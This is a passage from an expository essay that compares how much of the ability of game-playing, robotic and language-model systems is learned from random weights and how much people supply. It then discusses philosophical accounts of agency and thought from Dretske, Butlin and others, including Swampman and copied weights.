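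Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to explain as copying, because the benchmark's designers avoided making its games resemble existing ones. Astra also needed about half as many actions as people, while a system that reproduced recorded human play should need about as many as they do. But this difference also makes Astra look less like a person. Copying remains a good explanation of the behaviour that seems most human, such as casual chat and bowling with cubes.

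People also learn from others. A child who grew up alone would not invent bowling or English, yet nobody concludes that a child who learned both is only repeating what other people did. Learning from others therefore doesn't show that a learner is only copying. But children can try out what they copy as they learn, which pretraining doesn't allow. A child who hears "hot" can also touch the cup, while a language model takes in trillions of words about actions and their results before it performs any action.

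Reinforcement learning on tasks supplies some of the missing experience. The model's weights change according to whether its own attempts succeed or fail, so a habit of checking its work can persist because unchecked work failed. This is no longer imitation, even if the habit first came from human text. The experience is narrow, however. *ARC-AGI-3* observes that current reasoning models do best where they already have enough knowledge and where a program can check exactly whether an answer is correct. Software and mathematics meet both conditions, but most of daily life does not. Some researchers hope to do without human data, but today's agents still need it to make first attempts good enough to earn a reward.

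Training also stops once an agent is in use, so its weights don't change with experience. An Eko agent that discovers how to reach the Spire has to record the route in a file, and if it loses the file, it has to discover the route again. A child who burns a finger, by contrast, is permanently changed by it without having to write anything down.

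## How much was learned and how much was supplied

In all six cases, training turned random weights into useful ones. People also made many decisions before training began, and several of the systems would have learned almost nothing without those decisions. The table compares the cases on five questions.

| Case | Random at the start | Supplied by people | Learned | Compared with people or animals | Where it fails |
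|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go and chess | Every weight | Rules, tree search, convolution, the result of each game | Move probabilities and position values; in MuZero, also a world model | Far stronger, after more than 170 lifetimes of daily chess | Rings of stones that an amateur would notice (KataGo) |
| Video games | Every weight | Score, convolution; in Minecraft, staged rewards and simpler controls | Values of actions; in DreamerV3, also a world model | DQN at human level on 29 of 49 games, after 38 days of play on each | Games with rare rewards, and any new goal |
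| Simulated worlds | Every weight | Simulator, range of tasks, usable objects, reward | Strategies with objects; in AdA, trial and error with a memory | AdA improves about as fast as people on most test tasks, after 420 years of simulated play | Uses of objects that training rarely required |
| Robots | Every weight in the walking and football robots; often only an added part in newer ones | Detailed rewards, low-level control, often a simulator | Walking, getting up, kicking | Walking within an hour, but on an easier problem than a child's | New lighting, worn joints |
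| A newborn's experience | Every weight in most of the networks | Surroundings, choice of images, training signal or reward | Recognising an object from new angles, matching some words to pictures | Some networks that only watched equalled chicks; agents that chose their own movements nearly always failed | New backgrounds, cluttered scenes |
| Human text | Every weight before pretraining, but none before the model first acts | Text, people's preferences, checkable tasks, harness | Language, broad knowledge, ways of solving problems | GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions as people in unfamiliar games | Lasting learning during use |

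In every case, people supplied an architecture, a learning rule, an environment, and either a reward or data. When researchers took away one kind of help, they often relied more on another. AlphaZero learned without human games but could compute the exact position that any move would lead to. Dreamer 4 learned without practicing in Minecraft but needed recordings of human play. Language agents can start playing an unfamiliar game without a specially designed reward, but only after training on trillions of words that people wrote.

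People can supply less, and what they supply can be more general, but they supplied something in all six cases. MuZero was given less than AlphaZero and played about as well, and DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks.

The table leaves out the researchers' own trial and error, which is hard to measure. They try many designs and publish the ones that work. Mnih and colleagues chose DQN's settings by testing them on five of the games, and Smith and colleagues rewrote their reward after the robot learned to dive onto its head. Dupoux and colleagues describe this as outsourcing learning to human experts, who choose the data, order the training stages and start again when the result disappoints. The count of frames or games that a finished network needed doesn't include the failed attempts.

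### What random weights already favour

A network with random weights favours some behaviours over others. For example, suppose a single unit has two inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. It multiplies them by two weights, drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero. When both inputs are 0, the output is always 0. There are eight ways to assign a 0 or 1 to the other three combinations of inputs, but random weights do not produce all eight equally often.

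The architecture makes some rules common and others impossible before any training. A quarter of the time, both weights are negative and the unit never outputs 1. Another quarter of the time, both are positive and the unit outputs 1 whenever at least one input is 1. Four other rules, such as copying the first input, each occur one time in eight. The remaining two never occur, because no choice of weights makes the unit output 1 only when both inputs are 1, or only when exactly one is. An adjustable threshold would make the "both" rule possible, but the "exactly one" rule needs another layer of units.

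Nobody can list the rules a large network might follow, but researchers can test the network before training it. In the chick-chamber experiment by Pandey and colleagues, the untrained 10-layer convolutional network already had about a quarter of its final advantage over guessing, and the untrained 34-layer network had 86%. Part of that early advantage came from the classifier the researchers trained on the networks' outputs.

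An architecture's preferences can also be unhelpful, since the untrained transformers grouped objects by colour and not by shape.

A learner with no preferences at all would be worse off still, because it could record what it had seen but would have no basis for expecting one thing rather than another. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, illustrates this with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. A straight line through these points gives 10 as the next number. A more flexible curve, with five adjustable coefficients, can pass through the same four points and then reach 42 or any other number. The data do not rule out 42, so a learner that expects 10 must already favour simple patterns. More generally, the no-free-lunch theorem shows that every learning method does badly on some kinds of data.

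### How much a genome can specify

Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, argues that animals start with even more built in than networks do. Spiders, for example, are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and young raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Natural selection would favour such abilities. If two species end up equally capable, but one is almost fully capable at birth and the other needs a month to learn, more of the first will survive the month and breed.

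Evolution passes these abilities on through the genome, which is small compared with a brain. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or some 100 trillion connections. Specifying where one connection leads means picking one neuron out of 100 billion, and that takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. The full wiring diagram would need

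10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador gives the gap as at least a factor of a million, a slight overstatement that makes no difference to his argument. Even at one bit per connection, the diagram would be about 17,000 times too long.

The same calculation gives a different result for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Specifying each connection takes about 8 bits, so the whole wiring diagram takes fewer than 60,000 bits. The worm's genome is large enough to encode every connection, and worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

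A human genome, then, cannot specify a brain connection by connection. This does not imply that the brain starts out random and learns everything from experience, because random wiring cannot explain inherited behaviour. The instruction "connect at random" is short enough for any genome to hold, but it would give every animal a different diagram, so the mice of one species could not all inherit the same way of digging. Copying one particular random diagram into every animal would produce shared behaviour, but the diagram would be far too long for the genome to hold, because it has no pattern that would allow a shorter description. Inherited wiring has to be regular enough for short rules to generate it. For example, the single rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours can lay out a grid of any size.

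The arithmetic does not show how much of the brain's final organisation these rules determine. One short rule Zador mentions is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. Following this one-sentence rule produces a network with millions of finely adjusted weights. A genome could likewise encode a powerful learning method and leave the details to experience. What animals can do before they have had time to learn is better evidence for inherited wiring, but this evidence is weaker for people. Zador calls humans an outlier that may spend longer learning than any other animal.

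Many abilities are partly supplied and partly learned. When young rats first explore an open space, certain brain cells begin to respond to particular places, and together these cells form a map of the space. The tendency to form such maps is innate, but each map depends on where the rat has been.

If evolution supplied much of a child's ability, it is even harder to compare a network's training fairly with a child's experience. Zador suggests that training a network from random weights replaces both evolution and learning, so "supervised evolution" would be about as good a name for it as "supervised learning". AdA's 420 years of simulated play set its weights, somewhat as evolution sets up a brain, and the learning that resembles a person's took place in its memory over a few minutes. Counting all 420 years as AdA's experience would be like counting the lives of a child's ancestors as part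 of the child's own, but excluding them would ignore most of what made AdA learn quickly.

Pretraining also gives a network a prepared start, but it supplies all the weights, whereas a genome supplies a small set of rules. Zador thinks the genome's small size may help animals, since rules that must serve a whole brain are likely to be general. Some species have much larger genomes than ours, which suggests that ours could have grown if that had been an advantage. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* developed Zador's idea into an algorithm that compresses a network's weights into a much smaller description. Its results suggest that this compression favours simple circuits that a network can reuse and adapt.

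Zador concluded that only a machine built much like a brain could do what people do. Language agents have since weakened that conclusion, because transformers have little of the brain's inherited structure and still learned to converse and solve unfamiliar puzzles. But they learned from human writing, which may have passed on part of what evolution gave people.

### Nativism, empiricism and the starting state

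The dispute between nativists and empiricists about newborn animals also applies to artificial systems. In *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence*, Long (2024) calls a system nativist if it starts with features specific to a domain, such as a built-in representation of physical objects, and empiricist if it starts with only general ones.

On this definition, the six cases do not all fall on one side. DQN is close to the empiricist end because it used the same network design and learning rule for 49 games. AlphaZero's network is nearly as general, but the program around it contained the rules of the game. Smith and colleagues built knowledge about walking into their robot by limiting each joint. A language agent is strongly empiricist if we start from the random weights, but it already has a lot of specific knowledge after pretraining, so the classification depends on which moment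 we count as the beginning.

Long also separates two claims that people often confuse. The first, which he rejects, is that human-level AI is impossible without nativist design. The usual argument for it is modeled on an argument about children, who seem to hear and see too little to learn what they come to know. But an artificial system can have far more data than a child. Long also counts evolution as evidence against the claim. Natural selection started with no knowledge of objects or language and still produced minds that have it.

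The other claim is that nativist design is the most practical route. He sees a trade-off here, since a system doesn't have to learn knowledge that is built in. But he thinks the past decade favours empiricism, and he cites the "bitter lesson" of Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, that methods that exploit more data and computing keep overtaking methods in which people encode what they believe is the right knowledge. Most of the six cases fit this pattern. The robots fit it less well, because collecting data with a real body is slow and engineers still save a great deal of time by restricting how it can move.

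In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2023) defends a position he calls moderate empiricism. He argues that the success of neural networks makes it more plausible that rational thought can arise without innate theories or concepts. He accepts that some innate structure is necessary, since a mind with none could learn no more than a slab of stone. Even the behaviourists, who explained behaviour by conditioning and are the usual example of extreme empiricists, assumed innate needs, senses and reflexes.

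Buckner objects that the blank slate Marcus attacks has almost nothing except experience, a view hardly any empiricist has held, so refuting it achieves little. This is a fair criticism of how Marcus describes his opponents, but it doesn't answer Marcus's narrower complaint that DeepMind's phrase "tabula rasa" concealed how much AlphaZero had been given.

Buckner wants to settle the dispute by experiment. Engineers could give some agents innate abstract knowledge and others only general ways of acquiring it, then see which perform better or more like people. None of the six cases was such an experiment, because the systems differed in too many other ways.

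### Two networks that make their own data

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tel Aviv and Stanford, comes closer to a controlled comparison, although it varies the training data and not the starting weights. It begins with two transformers of the same design, both with random weights. The generator writes short computer programs, a simulated machine runs each program to produce a string of bytes, and the learner is trained to predict the next byte. Neither network trains on human text, images or any other natural data.

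The generator learns by reinforcement learning, so the researchers needed a reward for useful programs. They first considered rewarding sequences that the learner found hard to predict, but a program can produce such sequences by inserting random bytes, from which nothing can be learned. They chose a reward that compares how a new sequence would change the learner's weights with how those weights have changed since the halfway point of training so far.

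Suppose the learner has only two weights, and in that period the first has moved by 1 and the second has not. The reward is the sum, ignoring its sign, of each weight's past movement times the strength of the new sequence's push on it. (The actual formula also rescales each weight.) If a sequence pushes only the first weight, with a strength of 0.5, the reward is 0.5. A sequence the learner has already mastered pushes neither weight, so the reward is 0. Random bytes might push the second weight with a strength of 0.8, but the reward is still 0 because nothing the learner has learned so far has moved that weight. The generator therefore gets the most reward for sequences that extend what the learner is already learning.

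The system discovered programs for recognisable mathematical sequences, including the Fibonacci numbers, within 512 rounds, whereas writing programs at random would be expected to take more than 53,000. The learner's predictions of real text, images, speech, melodies and DNA also improved steadily as the researchers gave the two networks more computing power. For most kinds of data, the predictions improved about as fast as those of networks trained directly on that kind. They were not necessarily as good, though, and Cowsik and colleagues expect a learner without natural data to level off at a higher error.

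The learner could also learn a task from examples without changing its weights. It became almost perfect at reversing strings. When it saw sums of two numbers, it first copied earlier bytes, then gave those copies a lower probability. After about four examples it began to get the low-order binary digits right, and by eight examples the high-order ones.

The researchers also trained learners on two fixed sources of data, random programs in the same language and a set of artificial grammars. Learners trained on the random programs improved much more slowly, so a general source was not enough without a way to search it. People had designed the grammars with the nested structure typical of language, and learners trained on them did better on text and code than those trained by self-play. Self-play did much better on images, music and speech. This is the trade-off Long describes between help that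 is valuable in a specific domain and general learning that applies more widely.

People still supplied a good deal: the programming language, ten ready-made combinations of instructions, the transformer and the reward. The researchers selected the reward after trying several. They also chose the main training settings by checking predictions on real text and DNA. Cowsik and colleagues acknowledge that these checks were a limited leak of natural data into the experiment.

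All the networks had fewer than 25 million weights, so the method might not work as well at the size of a modern language model. At any size, internally generated practice cannot teach a network facts that could have been otherwise, such as the name of a city or how a particular door opens. The researchers say that such facts must come from contact with the world. In Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it*, Yoav Levine, who supervised the study, calls it a proof of concept but says it disproved the assumption that a model needs real-world data to learn anything useful. AlphaZero had already learned something useful without such data. The new finding is that general practice of this kind carries over to many kinds of real data. According to Science X, it also helped a model learn faster when real data followed.

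### Experience in place of human data

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want agents to learn mainly from contact with the world. David Silver led much of the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind. They argue that human data is running out in fields such as mathematics and coding, and that imitation cannot produce discoveries that no person has made. An agent that had learned only from the ideas of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and it would need to test those ideas against the world to find better ones.

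"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes agents that learn from one continuous stream of experience over months or years, with rewards based on the results of their actions. If a person judges a cake only by reading the recipe, the agent can't discover a good recipe that the person would underrate. It could discover one if someone ate the cake and reported how it tasted. A user could set a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and a network would turn it into a reward based on measurements like heart rate and sleep.

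Silver and Sutton concede that earlier reinforcement learning did not move from simulators, with their exact rewards, to the open-ended problems of real life. Human data brought generality, but they think the field gave up knowledge that systems discover for themselves in exchange. Their leading recent example, AlphaProof, combines human data with self-discovered knowledge. This DeepMind program, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more, or about a thousand for every human one.

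Events since 2025 support part of their case. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has made language models much better at acting, as their scores on unfamiliar games show. But those models all started from human text, so their progress is evidence that experience helps when added to human data, and little evidence that it can replace that data. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still think language models can advance much further.

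Silver left DeepMind to pursue the stronger version at a London company, Ineffable Intelligence. It aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", without large stores of human data. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion, although Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026) noted that it had no established commercial product. In September, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six “cofounders”* (Kahn, 2026) reported that four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues had joined. Three of them had worked with him on AlphaStar, a program that beat leading players of the video game StarCraft II. The news so far has been about money and staff, so the main evidence for the company's approach is still what its founders achieved elsewhere, mostly in games.

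Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab. They want to build an agent with a trillion weights that keeps learning while it acts and uses 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain. *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026) reported the launch in July. Sutton calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and says it needs fundamentally new ideas (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*).

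The founders' main argument, which they call the big world hypothesis, is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that it must keep correcting. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview published by the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, they call synthetic data "a big mistake" for this reason. Their view conflicts with the hope that a network could learn most of what it needs from practice it generates itself.

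Learning during use is difficult because new training can erase old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The one-weight network from the first section reached a weight of 3 to turn an input of 2 into 6. If it then trained only on a task that needs a weight of 1, its squared error on the old task would rise from 0 back to 16. A large network may have room for both skills, but gradient descent on the new task does nothing to preserve the old one. An agent that keeps its discoveries in files, like those on the island, avoids the problem because its weights don't change.

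Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm he helped develop. It regularly gives new random weights to a few units that contribute little, so the network can keep learning new things. That ability is different from remembering old things, so the algorithm alone gives his claim limited support. Oak Lab has presented an argument and a goal but has not yet demonstrated an agent that meets the goal.

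### An evolved starting state

Dupoux and colleagues agree that agents should keep learning after release, but they do not expect starting from random weights to be enough. Citing Zador, they note that no animal begins with a randomly initialised network. In their proposal, System A learns by observation and System B learns by action. A controller, System M, selects which of them learns, from what, and when.

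System M would monitor a few simple signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty or low energy, and respond by opening and closing the connections between the other parts. It would not handle images or movements itself. For example, the agent might explore when uncertainty is high, and replay memories and learn from them while resting. Some of the signals could be very crude. A newborn's preference for faces may be only a preference for a dark T-shape on a light background, yet it is enough to direct the infant's learning towards people.

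The controller's rules would stay fixed during the agent's life, which seems to conflict with the fact that people learn new ways of learning, for instance at school. Dupoux and colleagues reply that a fixed controller could still direct attention to a teacher's pointing or speech, so that much of what the agent later learned would come from other people.

Two nested loops would produce such an agent. A set of numbers φ, which acts as a genome, determines the controller and the starting weights of Systems A and B. In the inner loop, the agent lives in its environment and both systems learn. In the outer loop, a fitness function scores the agent's whole life, and the process adjusts φ so that later agents score higher. The starting state would then contain a good deal of knowledge, but no engineer would have written it in.

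Nobody has built this system, and Dupoux and colleagues think fully autonomous learners are probably decades away. One obstacle is that the outer loop might need millions of data points, and each one takes an entire life to produce. A million lives as long as AdA's training would add up to 420 million years of simulated play. The agents would have to learn from much less experience, and the simulators would have to run far faster than real time while remaining realistic. Even then, people would choose the environments and the fitness function.

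## Whether a history of learning is needed for thought and action

Engineers care how much of a network's ability was learned and how much people supplied, because this affects cost and performance. The American philosopher Fred Dretske thought it also determined whether a system could think. He held that behaviour is action only when thought governs it, and that thought governs it only if learning set up the link between an inner state and the behaviour. Two machines could therefore respond identically in every situation, yet one would not be acting because its links were built in rather than learned.

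Neural networks are a good test of this learning requirement. Most learn, so they seem to meet it more easily than any earlier machine. But engineers can also copy weights into a machine that has never practised, and in November 2026 researchers reported that a language model had written the weights of a Go-playing network.

### From correlation to belief

Dretske's *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) begins with a notion of information that does not involve minds. A signal carries the information that something is true if the probability that it is true is 1 given the signal and less than 1 without it. A fuel gauge's reading carries the information that a car has petrol if the gauge would never show that reading with an empty tank. The dependence has to be lawful, so if two telephones in different towns always rang together by coincidence, neither would carry information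 about the other's caller.

A fuel gauge carries information about the petrol in a tank but does not believe anything, so belief must involve more than carrying information. Dretske argued that a structure in the brain becomes a belief when learning gives it the role of carrying a particular piece of information. On this account, a belief can be false because the structure can occur when the thing it has the role of indicating is absent, much as a heart can fail to pump.

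Dretske later applied the idea to action. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) states the result as three conditions on a kind of behaviour.

1. An inner state of the system correlates with a feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce the behaviour when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with that feature.

A bird pecks at various things as it explores. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The pellets taste good, so pecking in that state brings a reward, and a connection forms between the state and the pecking. If the state had occurred at random, pecking in that state would not have reliably brought a reward, and the connection would not have formed. The correlation between the state and the pellets therefore helps explain why the bird now pecks at them. Dretske concluded that the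 state represents the pellets, and that the bird in some sense thinks they are there.

This explanation depends on the distinction between triggering and structuring causes in Dretske's 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, which Lockery and Stich (1989) discuss in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only when a light is on. A triggering cause starts the behaviour on a given occasion: the light affects the eye, which produces an inner state in the brain, and that state makes the paw move. A structuring cause explains why the rat's brain connects that state to that movement rather than another. A neuroscientist could describe the whole triggering process without mentioning what the inner state indicates, but the structuring explanation has to include it, since the state gained control of the paw only because it indicated the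 light.

Dretske had credited animals with less in a 1985 lecture, "Machines and the Mental". He described a police dog that wags its tail at the smell of marijuana. A state of the dog's brain means that marijuana is present, and that state causes the wagging. Dretske thought the meaning of such a state helps to explain why a person raises the alarm, but not why the dog wags its tail. Beckermann, in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, replied that meaning does not produce behaviour in this way even in people. He imagined a dog, Hasso, that has learned to run to the kitchen when a bell announces food. If its owner decides to ring the bell for rain instead, the bell's meaning changes, but Hasso still runs to the kitchen because it responds to the association it has learned.

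The distinction between triggering and structuring causes can explain Hasso's behavior. Hasso now runs because the bell was correlated with food in the past, and this remains true after the owner changes the rule. The bell's meaning does not act on him when the bell rings. By 1988 Dretske was willing to credit a conditioned rat with at least a simple kind of belief. But this answer to Beckermann makes thought depend on the past, since an inner state's current meaning depends on events that may have ended long ago.

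A thermostat fails Dretske's test because it has no history of learning. In Lockery and Stich's example, a metal strip bends as the day warms up, closes a circuit and opens a garage door. The strip indicates the temperature, which helps to explain why someone wired it to the door, perhaps to cool the house or let the dog out. But that explanation depends on what the person knew and wanted, not on anything the thermostat learned.

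### Whether a trained network is artificial

In his 1993 paper "Can intelligence be artificial?", Dretske concluded that it cannot. According to Butlin, he argued that real intelligence has to be a product of learning and that nothing artificial is a product of learning. If an engineer connects an inner state to a behaviour, the machine behaves as it does because of what the engineer knew. Butlin finds the conclusion surprising because Dretske's 1988 book had mentioned learning in neural networks.

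The argument works for a thermostat, but a trained network is only partly designed. DQN's designers chose its architecture, learning rule and reward, but they did not connect any inner state to moving the paddle up in Pong. Training connected an inner state to that movement because the state occurred when the ball was approaching and the paddle was too low, and moving up at such moments prevented the loss of a point. DQN's paddle movements therefore meet the third condition for the same reason as the bird's pecking.

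On Dretske's account, what a network learns can be its own even if its designers chose the reward. Someone could object that the learned connections still serve the designers' purposes, but an experimenter also chose the reward in Dretske's standard example. The rat got food only for pressing the lever while the light was on, and Dretske still counted what it learned as its own.

Dretske's conditions apply to kinds of behaviour, so a machine can meet them for some of its outputs but not others. The robot arm trained by Wu and colleagues learned to grasp objects, so its grasping could count as action. Its release of the objects could not, because the gripper opened automatically above the correct bin.

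A network that starts from random weights also has more to learn than the rat. In Dretske's account, the rat already has an inner state that indicates the light, and learning connects this state to a movement. The network's training usually has to produce the indicator as well. AlphaZero's network, for example, came to carry information about the king's safety only during training. The network is a better case for Dretske's theory than the rat because its designers supplied neither the indicator nor its connection to behaviour.

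Passing the test would not show that a network thinks as a person does. Lockery and Stich found that Dretske's theory fits what is known about conditioning in animals, but argued that it is a poor model of human thought. The theory offers a minimum standard, which may still be too easy to meet.

### Why learning alone does not give a system goals

Butlin's counterexample is AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Its training was supervised, meaning that it received the correct label after each attempt. Some pattern of activity in the trained network correlates with photographs of pandas and makes the network give a high probability to "panda". Training preserved the pattern's effect on the output because the pattern correlates with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all three of Dretske's conditions, yet it does not seem to pursue any goal. It performs a function,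 but that does not make it an agent, since a heart also performs a function and is not an agent.

In reinforcement learning, unlike in AlexNet's training, the feedback does not reveal the correct output, and each output affects the next input. A move in a video game changes the screen, whereas the label AlexNet gives one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next. A player must therefore learn which moves lead to situations where more points are available in order to do well.

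Butlin therefore proposes the "instrumental view", on which an agent has to produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning. That process also has to be sensitive to instrumental value, which means that it is influenced by information about which inputs follow from which outputs, and that it works to increase some form of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode. The two requirements have to be met together. For example, a robot that follows a programmed route through a maze makes each turn for the sake of later ones, but only because a programmer worked out the route.

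| System | Did it learn its responses? | Was the learning sensitive to later effects? | Agent on this view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No |
| Robot with a programmed route | No | No | No |
| AlexNet | Yes | No | No |
| DQN | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaZero | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language model after pretraining only | Yes | No | No |
| Language model after reinforcement learning on tasks with several steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
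| Network trained to copy DQN's choices | Yes | No | No |

DQN is Butlin's main example of an agent because the temporal-difference error can lead it to choose an action that brings no immediate reward.

Butlin does not discuss AlphaZero, which is a harder case because he denies that planning is enough for agency. A chess program that searches ahead with supplied rules and scores positions with a formula its programmers wrote has learned nothing. AlphaZero also searches with supplied rules, but it learns its move probabilities and position values from its own games. Part of its training resembles AlexNet's supervised training, since the search gives the network a target for each position and the network learns to match it. However, the search produces that target by working out what each move would lead to, and the position itself results from AlphaZero's earlier moves. The whole program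 therefore seems to qualify as an agent, even though each step of the network's training looks supervised.

### Language models before and after reinforcement learning

Butlin argues that a language model is not an agent after pretraining alone. During pretraining, the model predicts the next word of a passage that someone has already written, so its prediction can't change what comes next. When people later use the model, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but its training never rewarded it for choosing one word to make a better word possible later.

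Reinforcement learning on tasks with several steps changes this. Suppose a model has to repair a program and is rewarded only if the final version passes its tests. Running the tests early brings no reward in itself, but the resulting error message helps the model find the fault. Training strengthens the habit of running the tests because of what it leads to, and the instrumental view requires this kind of sensitivity to consequences.

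Training a model on people's preferences between replies is harder to classify. If each word counts as an output, the early words of a reply affect the later inputs, and the reward at the end covers the whole sequence. If the whole reply counts as one output, the model answers a single request and receives a single score, like a player choosing among slot machines with different average payouts. Butlin does not generally count systems that solve such problems as agents, because their choices do not change the situation they face next. He mentions InstructGPT, an early model trained on preferences, but doesn't say which description fits it.

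On this view, it is also possible for two systems to behave alike when only one is an agent. Engineers could record what DQN does on every screen and use supervised learning to train a second network to give the same responses. Butlin denies that the second network is an agent, because its own training did not depend on the consequences of its outputs. By the same reasoning, a robot that has only learned to imitate recordings of people operating it is not an agent, even if it folds laundry well. The robot model π*0.6 could be one, because it also learned from the results of its own attempts.

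Butlin considers a different view, that an agent is anything that can learn to act for the sake of later results. A network with random weights connected to a reinforcement learning program would then be an agent before its first move, and would stop being one when engineers froze its weights. He prefers to judge whether a network is an agent by what caused its outputs. On his view, a network becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does, and remains one after its weights stop changing.

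### Acting for a reason

A system can learn from the effects of its actions without considering those effects when it chooses. When DQN moves the paddle up, a high value for "up" reflects past rewards, but DQN does not predict where the ball will go. MuZero, by contrast, predicts what each move would lead to and compares the results before it plays. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems that search ahead with a model can do something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons".

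This is plausible because the search contains something like a reason for the program's move, namely that the move led to positions with higher values than the alternatives did. DreamerV3 is an intermediate case, since it uses its world model for practice but not to look ahead in the real game.

However, this sense of "reason" is thin. In his 2022 paper, Butlin describes R-Max, an algorithm that stores what it has learned about its environment in two tables and tries out every sequence of actions up to a fixed length. R-Max would presumably act for reasons in this sense too. A person can also doubt a reason, weigh it against a reason of another kind, or abandon the goal it serves, whereas AlphaZero compares moves only by their effect on the result of the game. KataGo's mistakes are a weaker objection. It acts on a bad estimate when it fails to save a ring of stones, but people also act for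 reasons that turn out to be mistaken.

### Evolution and design as alternatives to learning

In 1991 the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked why learning has to establish the connection between a situation, an inner state and a behaviour, when evolution or a designer could do so instead. Spiders are born ready to hunt. Presumably some state of a spider's brain correlates with nearby prey and triggers the attack, and spiders have this link because ancestors with it ate more and left more offspring. This is Dretske's third condition, except that natural selection replaces learning. Dretske's theory still implies that thought does not govern a spider's first hunt, although it might govern a later one that experience had improved.

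As Butlin explains, one reply is that without the learning requirement, plants and thermostats would count as agents. The flowers of the scarlet gilia change colour at the height of summer, so the plant must have an inner state that tracks the season, but few people would say it thinks. Butlin calls this reply unsatisfying. It shows that a theory of agency needs some condition to exclude the plant, but that condition could be flexibility or complexity instead of learning.

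A second reply is that an agent needs some independence from the information that shaped its original form. Learning provides this independence, because an agent that learns can do things that neither its genes nor its designers specified. This explains why learning is valuable, but even a newborn spider does more than repeat a fixed response when it adjusts its attack to the movement of its prey. Butlin accepts that the learning requirement needs further defence and grants it to Dretske for the sake of argument.

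Networks make Dennett's question harder to answer, because training can work like learning or like evolution. Engineers usually correct the weights by gradient descent. They can also make many random variants of a network, keep the ones that score best and repeat. Both methods could in principle produce the same weights. If only gradient descent counted as learning, whether a network acts would depend on how a computer calculated the corrections to its weights, which is hard to believe. But if the second method also counts, it is difficult to explain why natural selection does not. Butlin writes that having a goal requires a history of learning or selection of a particular kind, which leaves some room for natural selection, although his formal definition mentions only learning.

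### Swampman

Natural selection and design are still kinds of history, but the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a creature with no history at all. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, assembles an exact physical duplicate of Davidson. This Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to continue his work. No medical test could distinguish him from the original. But he has never learned anything, and he has no ancestors on which natural selection could have acted.

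If the learning requirement is right, Swampman's first steps towards the house are not actions and no belief guides them. Butlin accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent. Many people find the conclusion absurd, since the same things happen inside Swampman as inside someone who does act. Defenders can answer that intuitions about such an improbable event prove little, because everything we have ever called a thinker had a past. That answer is less effective for networks, because engineers can give a network a state that its own past did not produce, without relying on chance.

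### Copied weights

Trained networks are routinely copied. Haarnoja and colleagues trained their football networks in simulation and then copied the weights to real robots, which had never practised. Millions of people can talk to a language model at the same time because the company runs many copies of it. Butlin says that his claims about agency concern particular running systems, not the algorithms they run, so we can ask whether each copy qualifies as an agent on its own.

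Learning still explains a copy's weights, so a copy differs from Swampman. If the simulated robots had been rewarded for lying down, the real ones would lie down. Swampman would be the same whatever Davidson had learned, because he resembles Davidson only by chance. An account based on history can therefore say that a copy inherits its purposes from the original, much as a newborn's heart has the function of pumping because of what earlier hearts did.

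However, this reply makes it harder to exclude the network that learned to imitate DQN. Butlin excludes it because the effects of actions influenced only DQN, which supplied its training data, and not its own learning. But a robot with copied weights did no learning of its own. In both cases one system learned from the effects of its actions, and a second system then acquired the first one's responses. It is not obvious why the second system should be an agent if it copied the weights but not if it copied the behaviour. A defender could say that copying weights preserves the internal organisation that reinforcement learning produced, while imitation may produce a different organisation with the same outputs. But that makes present organisation part of the test for agency, and Butlin wanted history to decide it.

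### Useful networks inside random ones

A random network can also contain a useful smaller network before any weight has changed. The earlier task of turning an input of 2 into an output of 6 needs a total weight of 3. Suppose five parallel connections have random weights of 1.9, −0.7, 0.4, 1.2 and −2.1. Their total is 0.7, so the output is 1.4. If we keep only the first and fourth, the total is 3.1 and the output is 6.2, which is close to the target without the gradient descent we used before.

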